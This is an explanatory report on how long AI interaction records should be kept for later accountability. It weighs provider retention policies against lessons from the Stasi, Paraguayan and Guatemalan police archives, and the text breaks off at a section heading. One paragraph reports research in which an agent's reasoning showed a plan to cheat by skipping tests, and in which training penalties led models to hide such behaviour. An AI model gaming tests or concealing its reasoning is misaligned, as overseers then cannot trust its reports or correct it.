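# What retention of AI interaction records should look like for later accountability

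## What AI interaction records are and what later accountability needs

An AI interaction record, or log, is a stored record of an exchange with an AI system. It contains what a person entered and what the system produced, along with metadata such as the user's account, the time and the model version. Companies and governments now use these systems to make decisions, and individuals consult them about illnesses, debts and quarrels. The records may later be the best evidence of who did what, and in some cases the only evidence. They also contain much that people never meant an official to read. Rules on how long to keep the records, who holds them and who can access them must therefore consider both their value as evidence and the privacy of the people in them.

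*Accountability Capture* (Chappidi, Cobbe and colleagues, 2025), a study of record-keeping around algorithmic systems, uses the political scientist Mark Bovens's definition of accountability, which this report also follows. An actor owes an account of its conduct to a forum, such as a court or a regulator, and the forum can examine that account and respond. Without records, the forum would have to rely on the actor's word.

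### A refused claim, eight years later

Suppose that in 2026 a benefits office refuses a woman's disability claim. The office uses an AI agent, a system that carries out multi-step tasks using software tools, with little or no human input at each step. The agent read her application, looked up her earnings and drafted a refusal, which a caseworker approved. When she challenges the decision in 2034, the caseworker has left and nobody at the office remembers her case.

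The tribunal must consider several explanations, and who is at fault depends on which is true. The office may have told the agent to refuse doubtful claims. The agent may have retrieved another woman's earnings, or guessed when the earnings database failed to respond. The caseworker may have approved forty refusals in ten minutes. Or the claimant may have left out a medical form, in which case the refusal was correct. Nine kinds of record could help the tribunal establish what happened.

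| Record | What it would help to prove |
|---|---|
| System prompt (standing instructions that apply to every case) | Whether the office or its supplier had tilted the agent towards refusal before it saw any claim |
| Input | What the claimant submitted, and whether the medical form was there |
| Retrieved documents | Which earnings record and which edition of the rules the agent worked from |
| Reasoning text (notes the model produces on the way to an answer) | Which facts the agent appeared to weigh, and where it may have misread one |
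| Tool calls | Which databases the agent queried, what came back, and whether a query failed |
| Output | What the agent recommended, for comparison with the letter the claimant received |
| Human approval | Who signed off, when, and how long after the draft appeared |
| Model version | Whether the office was running a version with a known fault |
| Account data | Which office, employee or contractor ran the agent |

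An agent's activity log is the record of everything it received and did, including its tool calls and reasoning text. In *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025) argue that investigators need this log, along with documentation of the system and its tools, because the visible conversation often doesn't show the cause of an incident. For example, in May 2025 xAI's chatbot Grok began to bring up an alleged "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. xAI attributed this to a change in the system prompt. A user's transcript would have contained the strange answers but not the reason for them. The paper also describes a customer-service agent that gives generic advice whenever a limit on database queries stops it from reading a customer's order history. In the benefits case, a similar query failure would still produce a fluent refusal letter, and only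 the tool calls would show that the query had failed.

Reasoning text needs more caution. In one evaluation that Ezell and colleagues cite, an OpenAI agent's reasoning plainly showed its plan to cheat by skipping tests. The same research found that penalising a model for such reasoning during training can lead it to hide the behaviour. A tribunal could use reasoning text as a lead to check against the tool calls, but could hardly rely on it alone.

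The human approval is also weak evidence, in this case because the record may not show why the caseworker clicked. Chappidi and colleagues distinguish passive recording, which software does automatically, from active recording, which requires a person to write something down. The click can be recorded passively, but her reason is on record only if the office made her give one in 2026. The paper also separates records from a system, which describe how it ran, from records about it, such as risk assessments, test results and staff manuals. All nine items in the benefits case are records from the system, or close to it, so the tribunal would also need the procurement file to learn whether anyone tested the agent before it handled real claims.

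### Conduct and confidences

Much of the claimant's file, including the system prompt, the tool calls and the approval, records what a powerful body did to her. In her application, she disclosed personal information, including a diagnosis and perhaps the names of people who care for her. She may also have asked a consumer chatbot whether her illness counted as a disability, and given it details she left off the form.

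There is a strong case for keeping records of the office's conduct for a long time. The office held power over her, she could not see how it used that power, and the officials involved have an interest in the evidence disappearing. The case for keeping the evening conversation that long is weak, because it is not evidence that anyone abused power, and an insurer, an estranged relative or a hostile later government could use it against her.

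Whether someone is exercising power or confiding depends on their role in the exchange, and the type of account is a poor guide. A police chief who asks a consumer chatbot how to word an unlawful order is exercising power, even though the account is private. A clerk who asks the office's agent about her own pregnancy leave is confiding through an official account. Accountability records can also expose people because, as Chappidi and colleagues point out, they often collect information about those who use a system or are subject to it. Their survey of 100 practitioners found employees resisting record-keeping that their organisations had imposed for accountability.

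### What the companies keep

Whether any of this still exists in 2034 depends first on the retention period, which is how long someone must or may keep a record before deleting it. Laws such as the EU's AI Act set minimum periods for some records. Otherwise, much depends on the defaults of the provider, the company that develops or supplies the system, and the choices of the deployer, the organization that uses it in its own work.

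For individuals, OpenAI and Anthropic keep a saved chat until the user deletes it, according to *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT* and *How long do you store my data?*, while Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* provides for automatic deletion after a set period. Organisations have more control over retention in business products, according to OpenAI's *How we’re responding to The New York Times’ data demands* (2025) and Anthropic's *How long do you store my organization’s data?*. Retention is usually short by default for developers who reach the models through an API, an interface by which one program calls another. Agents that run on the provider's own servers are an exception because their sessions need stored material to continue, according to Anthropic's *API and data retention*. Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform and zero data retention* lists what Google's cloud service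 for organisations and developers stores. The retention periods below are as of late 2026.

| Service | Ordinary records | Flagged or reviewed records |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, ChatGPT for individuals | Until the user deletes them, then up to 30 days; temporary chats up to 30 days | Longer where security or legal duties require, with no fixed limit |
| OpenAI, ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu | As administrators choose; up to 30 days after deletion | Longer where the law requires |
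| OpenAI, API | Up to 30 days in abuse-monitoring logs; stored conversations and agent data until deletion | Longer where the law or protection from harm requires |
| Anthropic, Claude for individuals | Until the user deletes them, then up to 30 days; up to 5 years de-identified if the user allows training | Content up to 2 years, safety scores up to 7 |
| Anthropic, Claude for business | Until the customer deletes them, then up to 30 days | Content up to 2 years, safety scores up to 7 |
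| Anthropic, API | Up to 30 days; transcripts of agents on Anthropic's servers until deletion | Content up to 2 years, safety scores up to 7 |
| Google, Gemini for individuals | 18 months by default; 72 hours for temporary chats or with activity saving off | Up to 3 years once a human reviewer has seen the chat, even if the user deletes it |
| Google Cloud, organisations and developers | Request logging off by default; caches up to 24 hours; the Interactions API stores conversations unless the developer opts out | Up to 90 days for prompts that look abusive |

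A de-identified record has no names or other direct identifiers, though the person may still be recognisable from the rest. Google cuts the link between a reviewed chat and the user's account, which protects the user from casual exposure but also prevents them from deleting the chat. Google Cloud's 90-day rule covers only customers on its standard terms; those with a negotiated master agreement are exempt by default.

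None of the fixed retention periods reaches eight years. Anthropic's safety scores come closest, but a score would be of little use to a tribunal without the text behind it. Anthropic also stores for six years, by default, transcripts that its Compliance API captures from agent applications on employees' own machines. By 2034, the benefits case would therefore depend on records kept "until deletion" and any copies the office had made for itself. The office, whose conduct is being challenged, decides whether to delete either. The claimant's evening conversation, meanwhile, could still be in her ChatGPT or Claude account, because nothing removes it until she acts. The defaults that sensibly let ordinary users control their private conversations also let institutions control the evidence of their own conduct.

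### Zero data retention

Under zero data retention, the provider does not store a customer's inputs and outputs. OpenAI grants it to approved API customers, and Anthropic grants it mainly to organisations that use its API or its coding tool. To get it on Google Cloud, a customer must turn off caching, leave request logging off and avoid certain features. One of these features uses Google Search and stores queries for up to three days, and customers cannot opt out of that storage.

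Providers still keep some data under "zero data retention" arrangements. OpenAI retains images that a classifier marks as possible child sexual abuse material, and it keeps audit logs of administrative changes, such as new users and access keys. It can also withdraw the arrangement for particular models and customers after written notice. Anthropic keeps the results of its safety classifiers and may hold flagged content for up to two years.

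Providers now retain more records from the strongest models. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* introduced a 30-day retention rule on June 9, 2026, for the models the company considers most dangerous if misused, including Claude Fable 5.2, its most capable generally available model. The rule applies on every platform that offers these models. Anthropic's *Covered Models* explains that some misuse can be detected only across many requests. Some business customers can still get a temporary exemption, and a newer arrangement lets eligible organisations keep the monitoring data in their own cloud storage. Google Cloud logs all prompts and responses for up to 30 days when its customers use these Anthropic models.

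All of this helps the provider find customers who abuse the model. Thirty days may be enough to catch a hacker, but a benefits claimant may have only just received her letter by then.

There are still good reasons for zero data retention. A hospital or law firm may have confidentiality duties that forbid an outside company from keeping a copy, and nobody can leak or seize a record that does not exist. When a US court ordered OpenAI in 2025 to keep even deleted chats, the order did not affect customers with zero data retention, because OpenAI had no chats of theirs to keep. The deployer can also keep its own log under this arrangement. But the claimant loses a second copy, held outside the office, that she could compare with the office's version if she suspected that someone had altered it.

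### The right to know

Two UN reports contain the nearest thing to an international standard for such evidence. Both are about impunity, the situation in which nobody can bring perpetrators to account. *Question of the impunity of perpetrators of human rights violations* (Joinet, 1997) proposed 42 principles, and the International Council on Archives (ICA) counts five that concern archives. Orentlicher, the UN's independent expert, revised the principles in *Updated Set of Principles for the Protection and Promotion of Human Rights* (2005).

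Both begin from a right to know. Victims and their families have a right to the truth about what happened, whether or not any court case is under way. Joinet also describes a people's collective right to know the history of its oppression, both to prevent a repetition and to answer those who later deny it. The victims' right is "imprescriptible", meaning it does not lapse with time, but it is of little use if the evidence has not survived.

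Both reports base a duty to preserve archives on this right. States should use technical measures and penalties to stop anyone removing, destroying, concealing or falsifying archives. Orentlicher adds that the duty holds whether or not a state sets up a truth commission. Victims and relatives who want to claim their rights should have access, as should accused people who need the files for their defence. Historians should also have access, within limits that protect the privacy and safety of the people in the files. Joinet would not let a government cite national security to keep courts out of an archive, but Orentlicher permits it in exceptional circumstances, if the law prescribes the restriction, the government shows it is necessary, and an independent judge can review it.

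Joinet's rule for people named in an intelligence service's files closely follows the difference between conduct and confidences. Information about an individual in those files "shall not by itself constitute incriminating evidence" unless several other reliable sources corroborate it. The rule does not apply to the service's top officials and established staff. A secret police file is decent evidence of what the secret police did but poor evidence about the people they watched. Orentlicher's version omits this rule but still requires a commission to try to corroborate accusations before it names anyone.

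Both texts also let anyone find out whether an archive names them and contest a file by submitting a reply. Under Orentlicher's wording, the archive must cross-reference the reply and produce both documents whenever someone requests the original. If the benefits agent had used another woman's earnings, the claimant could file a correction, and anyone who later requested the record would receive both.

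These principles fit AI records only partly. They are guidelines for states and concern grave violations of human rights and the laws of war, a threshold that a wrongly refused benefit will usually fall far below. Orentlicher's definition of archives covers government agencies, courts and truth commissions, but not a private company's servers. The more basic problem is that the principles deal with files that already exist when a regime falls, after the harm of compiling them has happened. A retention rule for AI determines in advance which files will exist, and a duty to preserve an existing archive, such as that of a secret police force, does not justify creating a new one.

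That is why the history of real archives matters, and four questions help apply it to AI. The first is whether the institution recorded its own conduct or other people's confidences. The second is who the custodian was, meaning the body physically holding the records, when power changed hands. Joinet thought this important enough to require that an archive's existing head stay on only if explicitly reappointed. The third is who could read the records, and under what rule. The fourth is whether the people in the records then received redress or suffered further harm. Redress could take the form of truth, compensation, rehabilitation, or the prosecution or removal of those responsible.

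## East Germany: the Stasi files opened under a special law

The Ministry for State Security, or Stasi, was East Germany's secret police and also ran its foreign espionage. In 1989 it had 91,000 full-time staff and 189,000 informers in a country of 16.4 million people, and its central card index covered six million people (Jedlitschka 2012). According to *The Lives of Others*, Jedlitschka's study of the archive, nobody had ever opened a secret police's files to the public so widely. The Stasi had collected the files to keep people obedient. After 1991 those people used them to learn who had informed on them and to claim compensation, and public employers used them to screen out former informers.

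### How the files survived

In the autumn of 1989, as mass protests brought down the communist government, Stasi officers began to destroy their files. When the shredders broke down, the officers tore the paper by hand and stuffed it into bags, meaning to burn it or treat it with chemicals later. On the morning of December 4, people in Erfurt saw dark smoke from the chimneys of the Stasi's district headquarters. A women's group and other residents occupied the building and the Stasi prison next door, where they stored the remaining files for safekeeping. Occupations followed across the country, and on January 15, 1990, protesters got into the Berlin headquarters.

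They saved most of the paper. The Stasi Records Archive now holds 111 kilometres of records. About 51 kilometres are files that the Stasi had already moved to its own central archive, and almost all of these survived. The other 60 came from the rooms of officers who were still using them, and the Stasi tried hardest to destroy the files kept there. The officers targeted the records of their most recent work. Of the torn documents that staff had pieced together by 2012, three-quarters dated from 1985 to 1989, according to Jedlitschka.

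In February 1990 the opposition agreed at the Round Table, where it was negotiating the transition with the old parties, to let the Stasi's foreign intelligence branch, the HVA, dissolve itself. HVA officers had argued that exposure would endanger their agents abroad, and by that summer they had destroyed most of their files. The government also ordered the destruction of the Stasi's electronic data in February, but activists saved about 20,000 disks, tapes and other devices.

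A copy of the HVA's card index survived because the US Central Intelligence Agency had acquired it on microfilm, in circumstances that are still unclear. In the early 2000s the CIA gave Germany about 300,000 digitised records, known as the Rosenholz files. By then archivists had reconstructed an HVA database that listed what each agent had delivered. Until the handover, a foreign intelligence service had decided for about a decade who could read the index, and in 2011 Britain refused to return its share in case it exposed Britons who had spied for the Stasi. The index is also easy to misread because the HVA kept cards on its targets as well as its spies, and at least nine in ten of the people listed never worked for it. Leaked informer lists in Poland caused similar confusion.

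### The torn paper today

Stasi officers spent a few months tearing up files. In 1990 the archive took over about 16,000 containers of the torn paper, mostly sacks, according to the German government's latest report to parliament on the files, *Evaluierungsbericht zum Transformationsprozess des Stasi-Unterlagen-Archivs in das Bundesarchiv* (Bundesregierung, 2026). The archive's own count is about 15,500. By January 2026 staff had restored about 1.74 million sheets by hand from around 600 containers, and about 15,400 remained. A working group began the job in 1995, and at the average pace since then, the rest would take nearly 800 more years.

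A pilot project begun in 2007 tried to speed this up with software that matched scanned fragments by features such as shape, colour and handwriting. It reconstructed about 91,000 pages from 23 containers before it stalled in 2016. The scanners could not handle the volume, and the software left too much for people to correct. The government ended the contract in 2023, and a new search that year found no supplier with a system already doing comparable work. The archive has proposed a €3 million pilot but has no money for it, and the full job could cost tens or even hundreds of millions of euros.

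### Open or sealed

East and West Germans also argued about what to do with the intact files. Some wanted to seal or even destroy them, because they feared revenge on informers. Others wanted the files opened so that victims could find out what had happened to them, people who had betrayed their neighbours could be kept out of public office, and the public could learn how the secret police had operated.

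An early plan would have sent the Stasi's files to Germany's Federal Archives, where ordinary rules keep personal files closed for decades. In September 1990 activists reoccupied rooms at the Stasi's Berlin headquarters, and some went on hunger strike, to keep the files in the East and open them to victims. In December 1991 parliament passed a special law that opened the files.

### Who may see what

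The *Stasi Files Act* (1991), better known as the Stasi Records Act, allows organisations to use the files only for purposes it lists. Jedlitschka says a special law was needed because the Stasi had compiled the files illegally, so they required stricter protection than ordinary government papers, and because people needed access to them at once. Legislators therefore dropped the usual closure periods and made access depend on who was asking. The Act distinguishes four classes of person.

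| Class | Who belongs to it | What they may see |
|---|---|---|
| Data subjects | People the Stasi deliberately spied on | Their own files, free and without giving a reason; the real names of identifiable staff and informers who reported on them |
| Third parties | Other people about whom the Stasi collected information | The same, if they help to locate the material and the search is not out of proportion to their interest |
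| Employees | Full-time staff, and informers who had agreed to supply information | Their own personnel records; the reports they wrote only for a legitimate reason, and only if victims' interest in secrecy does not outweigh it |
| Beneficiaries | People whom the Stasi supported, protected from prosecution or knowingly allowed to commit crimes | Their own records, unless a senior authority objects in the public interest |

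Archive staff must classify a person separately for each piece of information, according to why the Stasi recorded it, so the same person can be an informer in one file and a victim in another. This comes close to separating records of the exercise of power from records of private confidences.

When victims receive copies, staff black out information about other victims and third parties but leave the names of Stasi employees and informers readable. If an informer appears under a code name, the victim can ask for the real one, and staff cannot refuse on the ground that the informer wants to stay anonymous. The exception is anyone who was under 18 at the time. The Federal Archives can now identify the person behind more than 64% of the code names that victims ask about (Bundesarchiv, 2025).

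Researchers and journalists get less information about people in public life, and staff may release part of a paragraph while redacting the rest. The Bundesarchiv's *Why are Stasi files redacted?* gives the invented example of a public prosecutor who followed the Stasi's advice on what charges to bring. Researchers may read about that because he was acting in office. Staff would black out the same file's mention that he has two children and likes sailing.

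Access would be dangerous without limits on how the information is used. The Act forbids anyone to use information against a person if the Stasi gathered it by spying on them. An employer who learned from a Stasi report that an applicant had once had an affair could not lawfully reject the applicant for it. An authority can still use the file to show that someone lied in a claim for compensation, and the ban does not protect people from prosecution for certain serious crimes. Intelligence services may not use files on victims except in narrow cases such as counterespionage, and they had to hand over any such files without keeping copies. Anyone who publicly discloses victims' personal data from the original records without consent risks up to three years in prison.

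The archive must also record its own use of the files, including each time someone consults a record and why. Outside users cannot search the files themselves, so archive staff search for them. This is slow, but it stops curious applicants from browsing other people's files.

If a victim disputes something in a file, staff must add a note saying so, but the original entry stays. Orentlicher's later UN principles go a little further by calling for the person's own reply to be attached. The Act as it stood in 1998 would also have let victims ask, from 1999, for their personal data to be removed from the originals, unless research or another person's need for evidence outweighed the request. Parliament later repealed this right. The archive now keeps victims' files permanently, though victims can control who reads them.

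A federal commissioner originally held the files. Parliament elected the commissioner for five years, and the office was independent of ministers in its day-to-day decisions. The first commissioner was Joachim Gauck, an East German pastor who later became Germany's president. The Federal Archives took over the files in June 2021, but the special law still governs access. About 1,300 people work on the files, according to the archives' *Tasks and Structure*.

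### Seven and a half million requests

From 1991 to the end of 2021 the archive received 7.35 million requests, according to the Stasi Records Archive. Of these, 3.34 million came from citizens who wanted to see files. Another 3.44 million concerned pensions or vetting, the checking of office-holders and applicants for past work with the Stasi. A further 517,419 concerned rehabilitation, compensation or criminal investigations, and journalists and scholars made 38,430. These figures count requests rather than people. Many citizens applied more than once, and employers sometimes check the same person repeatedly.

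The Bundesarchiv reported a total of 7,540,177 requests by June 2025. New requests have averaged about 41,000 a year since 2021, and the federal government expects a marked rise in 2026 because of changes to compensation law. An applicant with a substantial Stasi file may wait up to 15 months for it. The first search finds nothing in about 40% of cases, although the applicant may still appear in someone else's file.

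When an employer or parliament asks for someone to be vetted, the archive reports what the files contain, and the employer or parliament decides what to do. Between July 2023 and June 2025, checks on 588 local politicians and officials found signs of Stasi work in 16 cases. Security clearance checks on 7,574 people found them in 390 cases. In nine cases, public employers already had concrete grounds for suspicion, and the files supported the suspicion in all nine.

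The Act limits how long this evidence can be used against someone. From August 1998, the archive could no longer report informers to many kinds of employer if their activity had ended before 1976, unless they had committed crimes or were seeking senior public office. All vetting was to end 15 years after the Act took effect, but parliament has extended it for a narrower range of posts. In both cases, the file remains available to the victim after an employer has lost the right to use it. The law can therefore set quite different time limits for keeping records and for using them, which is a useful precedent for records that are valuable to one person but could harm another.

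The files have also helped people obtain compensation, though often only through a check that the claimant had not worked for the Stasi. In the same two years, courts asked the archive about 865 people whose criminal rehabilitation they were considering, and other authorities asked about 5,105 people seeking compensation. Nearly half of those 5,105 cases concerned a pension for people whom East Germany had unjustly imprisoned. For these the archive usually does only that check, because having worked for the Stasi would rule out payment. Claims about persecution at work or damage to health in prison take much longer, because staff have to search large files for evidence of what happened.

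A 2025 reform gave the files new uses. It raised the pension, removed the means test and made it easier to prove damage to health, according to the Berliner Aufarbeitungsbeauftragter, Berlin's commissioner for dealing with the legacy of the dictatorship. It also introduced one-off payments to victims of *Zersetzung*, the Stasi's covert campaigns to demoralise people by interfering in their lives. A victim may never have known that the Stasi caused the loss of a job or friendship, so the file may be the only proof. These payments came 35 years after the Stasi ended, and a shorter retention period would have destroyed the evidence for them.

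### Why few people went to prison

Prosecutors investigated roughly 100,000 people for crimes committed under the East German state and charged about 1,700. Courts convicted about 750. Most received fines or suspended sentences, and only a few dozen went to prison. Stasi crimes were just one category, and Humboldt-Universität zu Berlin's documentation of the trials has separate volumes on election fraud, violence at the border, corruption, espionage and the perversion of justice.

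The main obstacle to prosecution was the law rather than a shortage of files. Under the treaty that unified Germany, courts could generally convict people only of acts that had been crimes in East Germany at the time. The Stasi had ignored the civil rights in East Germany's own constitution when it opened letters and tapped telephones, and its victims could not take it to court. But German judges found no East German criminal statute that covered routine phone-tapping. The Constitutional Court largely shielded spies who had operated from East German soil, and by late 2000 time limits had ended most of the remaining cases.

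Some critics called the trials victors' justice. Others saw a "cold amnesty" for the old regime, or complained that courts punished minor figures and let the powerful go. In *Die Strafverfolgung von DDR-Unrecht*, Marxen, Werle and Schäfter (2007) compiled final figures after the last proceedings had ended, and concluded from them that these criticisms were wrong and that the courts had essentially done their job. That is a fair defence of judges who had to apply the law as it stood, but it offers little to people whose careers the Stasi had wrecked by lawful or unpunishable means. Their redress had to come from compensation, vetting or learning the truth.

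German law sets no time limit on prosecuting murder, so the Stasi files still matter in murder cases. In 2023 and 2024 a Berlin court tried a former Stasi officer for killing a Polish man at the Friedrichstraße border crossing in March 1974. The court still needed the records half a century after the killing, and the Bundesarchiv searched them extensively throughout the trial. The court convicted the officer and sentenced him to ten years in prison.

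### How far to trust the files

Many of the files rest on reports by informers, who had reasons to lie. Some wanted to please their handlers, and some had a grudge. The Stasi also falsified evidence. In the 1960s it manipulated Nazi-era documents as part of a campaign against Heinrich Lübke, West Germany's president.

The usual reply is that the Stasi produced such forgeries for outsiders, whereas its own officers relied on the internal files and had an interest in getting them right. This is a reasonable argument, but it supports some records more than others. An officer's order to open someone's post is good evidence that the Stasi meant to do it, but an informer's account of what that person said at dinner is much weaker evidence of what was said. The ban on using surveillance records against the victims reduces the damage that a false report can do to them, but it doesn't protect someone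 whom the files falsely describe as an informer. The Act also has no equivalent of Joinet's rule on corroboration.

People accused of informing have some other protections. The Act counts someone as an informer only if they agreed to supply information, and the archive doesn't report people in a vetting check if the files show that they signed up but never supplied any. It gives priority to requests from victims who want to clear themselves of the accusation, and they can challenge its decisions in court. One woman recently sued over the archive's decision to class part of her file as that of an informer, but the Berlin administrative court rejected her claim because it found enough evidence that she had agreed to report to the Stasi. Such an agreement is easier to establish from a file than whether the person harmed anyone. Only nine lawsuits over the use of the files were before the court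 between July 2023 and June 2025, but that is weak evidence of accuracy, since many people may have been unwilling to discuss such an accusation in public.

The agency that kept the Stasi files had at one time employed at least 79 former Stasi members, and 52 still worked there in 2009. Most had been bodyguards, though a few had been archivists or technicians. An official inquiry raised the suspicion that some could have tampered with records, and the agency barred former officers from entering the archive alone.

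One argument for hiring former Stasi staff was that they knew the system. Jedlitschka explains that the Stasi left the archivists no organisational plans or instructions for its card indexes, which took them years to work out. But few victims would accept that as a reason to give former Stasi officers access to their files, and most of those hired had not been archivists. In 2011 parliament barred the agency from employing former Stasi staff. The archive now vets job applicants, and its checks on 30 of them between 2023 and 2025 found no Stasi connections.

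### The Kohl case

The Stasi had eavesdropped on Helmut Kohl, the chancellor who oversaw reunification. In 2000, during a scandal over secret donations to his party, journalists and researchers wanted to see what the Stasi had recorded. The Act allowed the release of files on politicians in office "unless they are data subjects or third parties". The agency had read this exception narrowly and released material about politicians' public roles. Kohl sued, arguing that he was a data subject like any other victim because the Stasi had spied on him.

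The courts agreed with Kohl in 2002. Parliament then amended the Act to allow releases about public figures under certain conditions, and Kohl went back to court. A 2004 judgment allowed researchers to see some of the material if they kept it confidential and did not identify him, but they could not see recordings or transcripts of private conversations. Journalists could generally get only material that appeared to come from public statements or earlier reports, because the rest had probably come from surveillance or other violations of his rights.

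The objection to this outcome is that a former head of government could use a law for victims to keep evidence about himself from the public. If the tapes did show illegal donations, voters had a strong interest in knowing. But by releasing the material, a democratic government would have published the results of an illegal wiretap, and any politician whom a hostile service had bugged could have expected the same. The judgment left another route to accountability open, because the *Stasi Files Act* separately extends the powers of parliamentary committees of inquiry to the files.

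## Guatemala and Paraguay: police files found by chance and used in court

East German protesters knew where the Stasi kept its files, but the police in Paraguay and Guatemala kept theirs hidden for years after the repression ended, and neither country had a special law for opening them. A former political prisoner found the Paraguayan files while looking for his own file, and inspectors worried about explosives found the Guatemalan ones. Both archives were used as evidence in court, and the Guatemalan trials show in unusual detail which papers helped to convict people.

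### One man's request in Paraguay

General Alfredo Stroessner ruled Paraguay until 1989. In the 1970s his police jailed and tortured Martín Almada, a teacher. Paraguay's 1992 constitution introduced habeas data, the right to see what official registries hold about you and learn what it is for. People can also ask a judge to order the correction or destruction of entries that are wrong or unlawfully harm them.

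Almada petitioned for his police file. In December 1992 he went with a judge to a police station in Lambaré, near the capital, and found thousands of files on detainees, according to New Tactics, a collection of human rights methods. The papers weighed about five tons, and Paraguayans call them the Archives of Terror.

The Paraguayan files included evidence of Operation Condor, a secret arrangement through which South American military governments hunted each other's exiled opponents. One document is an invitation from the head of Chile's secret police to Paraguay's police chief to attend the November 1975 meeting in Santiago that founded the operation. Another records that Paraguay handed over five Argentine and Uruguayan prisoners in May 1977. They left on an Argentine navy plane and never reappeared. Survivors had already described such cooperation, but governments could dismiss their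 accounts more easily than police records. The files could prove only the part of Condor that involved Paraguay.

Almada's right covered only his own file. If the police had simply handed it to him, the rest might have stayed hidden. The search opened the whole archive because a judge was there to take control of what they found. Habeas data could also have led to the destruction of evidence, since a prisoner may want a false accusation removed from his file even though it proves that the police made it.

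### Eighty million pages in a police compound

Guatemala's civil war lasted from 1960 to 1996, and government forces fought it partly by killing and abducting civilians. *Invisible, Silenced, and All but Abandoned* (Doyle and Dorfman, 2025) reports that the country's truth commission blamed the army, police and paramilitaries for 93% of the abuses it documented, and estimated that about 200,000 unarmed civilians were killed or disappeared. The security forces gave the commission no access to their archives. According to the University of Texas at Austin's *About AHPN*, the government and police had long denied that the police archive existed.

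Guatemala's National Police was disbanded after the 1996 peace accords, but its records survived. In July 2005 an explosion at an army munitions dump frightened people who lived near a police compound in Guatemala City, and they asked for an inspection. A team from the state's human rights ombudsman found rooms full of documents, many soaked by rain and overrun by rats, bats and cockroaches. The documents amounted to about eight kilometres of paper, or 80 million pages, and the oldest dated from 1892.

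Doyle and Dorfman describe the warehouse as long abandoned, but López, Vejarano and Price (2016) say in *Una Mirada al Archivo Histórico de la Policía Nacional* that the new police force had continued to use the files for its own purposes. If so, the papers may have survived partly because the police still needed them.

The ombudsman took charge of the site. Staff cleaned off mould and insects, tried to return the papers to their original order and scanned them. The order matters because a memo's place in an office's correspondence can show who knew of it, which is hard to tell from a loose memo. Foreign governments and foundations paid for the work through the United Nations Development Programme. By late 2014 the staff had cleaned and scanned more than 17 million sheets.

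### How to sample an archive without a catalogue

Reading everything could have taken decades. The staff also expected critics to say that they had picked out only the damaging papers. That charge was easy to make because the archive's director, Gustavo Meoño, was a former guerrilla leader. In 2006 the staff consulted Patrick Ball of the Human Rights Data Analysis Group (HRDAG), a US organisation that applies statistics to evidence of abuses, and he proposed a random sample.

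Random sampling normally starts from a list of everything in the collection. The archive had no list of documents, but it had a register of the places where paper lay, with measurements. Guzmán, Guberek and colleagues (2013), in *Studying Millions of Rescued Documents*, explain how they used it in the first nine rounds, or waves:

1. They chose rooms at random, giving a room with more metres of paper a higher chance. Most waves covered 22 or 23 rooms.
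2. They divided 300 sampling points among those rooms in proportion to the paper in each. If the chosen rooms held 1,000 metres in total, a room with 50 metres would get 15 points. They then picked containers, such as shelves, cabinets, sacks or patches of floor, again favouring those with more paper.
3. Fieldworkers measured a container's height, width and depth, and multiplied each by a random number to get a point inside it. They took the bundle or folder at that point. If they hit empty space, they noted it and tried again.
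4. They picked a random millimetre in the bundle's height and took the set of papers there, plus the next two sets.

Each wave of sampling produced about 900 sets of papers and took two to three weeks. The waves were short because nobody knew how long the money or political support would last, and because archivists were moving the papers as they cleaned them. To estimate anything about the whole archive, the statisticians had to know each document's chance of selection, which was hard to calculate if someone split or merged containers during a wave. About a fifth of containers caused this problem.

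In February 2007 a sinkhole swallowed a street block less than a mile from the archive, and staff hurriedly packed the records into boxes in case they had to evacuate them. Daniel Guzmán, the HRDAG statistician who led the sampling design, describes this in *Speaking Stats to Justice*, published in *Chance*. For the tenth wave of sampling, his team dropped the container stage and chose random points throughout the buildings. Most of those points were in empty air.

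The team had sampled 20,000 documents by April 2009, but the final data, from eleven waves of sampling, cover about 18,000. Coders recorded each document's author, recipient and date, and any event mentioned, such as an arrest or a death. López and colleagues give these estimates for the whole archive. The confidence interval is calculated so that, if the sampling were repeated many times, 95% of the intervals would contain the true figure.

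| What the sample estimated | Estimate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| All documents in the archive | 46.1 million | 40.9 to 51.2 million |
| Documents from 1960 to 1996 | 36.5 million | 31.4 to 41.7 million |
| Share of those that mention an event such as an arrest, killing or disappearance | 19.9% | 17.6% to 22.3% |
| Share of those that are index cards, mostly on people | 4.5% | 2.1% to 6.8% |
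| Documents showing contact between police and army | 94,000 | 44,000 to 143,000 |

The sample worked well for common features but badly for rare ones. About one document in 500 shows contact with the army, so a sample of this size would contain only a few dozen of them. The upper end of the estimated range is therefore three times the lower end. In the first nine waves, coders found eight mentions of surveillance and thirteen of interrogation. Guzmán and colleagues could not tell whether the police rarely did these things or rarely wrote them down.

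Researchers couldn't use the sample to count victims either, because several documents might mention the same killing, and one document might list many deaths, including natural ones. López and colleagues estimate that 2.3 million documents record a death, but they don't convert this into a number of people. A sample also can't show what the police destroyed before 2005 or be used to find the papers about a particular missing person, so families and prosecutors still needed archivists to search for names.

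### The García case

Edgar Fernando García was an engineering student, a union leader at a glass factory and a member of the outlawed communist party. On February 18, 1984, police stopped him and his friend Danilo Chinchilla outside a market in Zone 11 of Guatemala City. They shot Chinchilla in the leg and pushed García into a van, and his family never saw him again.

Chinchilla's comrades rescued him from hospital, and he taped an account of the abduction before security forces seized him too, seven months later. García's wife, Nineth Montenegro, helped found an organisation of relatives of the disappeared and later entered Congress.

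In October 2010 two former police agents, Héctor Roderico Ramírez Ríos and Abraham Lancerio Gómez, stood trial for forced disappearance, in which state agents abduct someone and conceal what became of them. Velia Muralles, an investigator at the police archive, testified about hundreds of documents. *27 Years Later, Justice for Fernando García* (Doyle and Willard, 2011) publishes the main ones.

The first group of documents came from a joint operations centre through which the army and police coordinated "cleansing operations" against suspected subversives. One was an order, dated February 17, for a member of the police to carry out an operation between nine and noon the next day. Another document from the same day divided the city among police units, with a hand-drawn map that assigned Zone 11 to the Fourth Corps, the defendants' unit. A patrol chart for February 18 also put the Fourth Corps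 in Zones 11 and 12 between nine and noon.

So far the papers had placed a unit near the market, but not the two defendants. Their names appeared in a list of officers whom the Fourth Corps wanted to decorate. It credited them and two colleagues with encountering "two subversives" who had firearms and propaganda, at the market in Zone 11 at 11 a.m. on February 18. The place and time matched the abduction.

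The court sentenced both men to 40 years in prison, the maximum. It could not convict them of illegal detention, because the time limit for that crime had expired. The judges also told prosecutors to investigate the men's superiors.

### From the agents to the police chief

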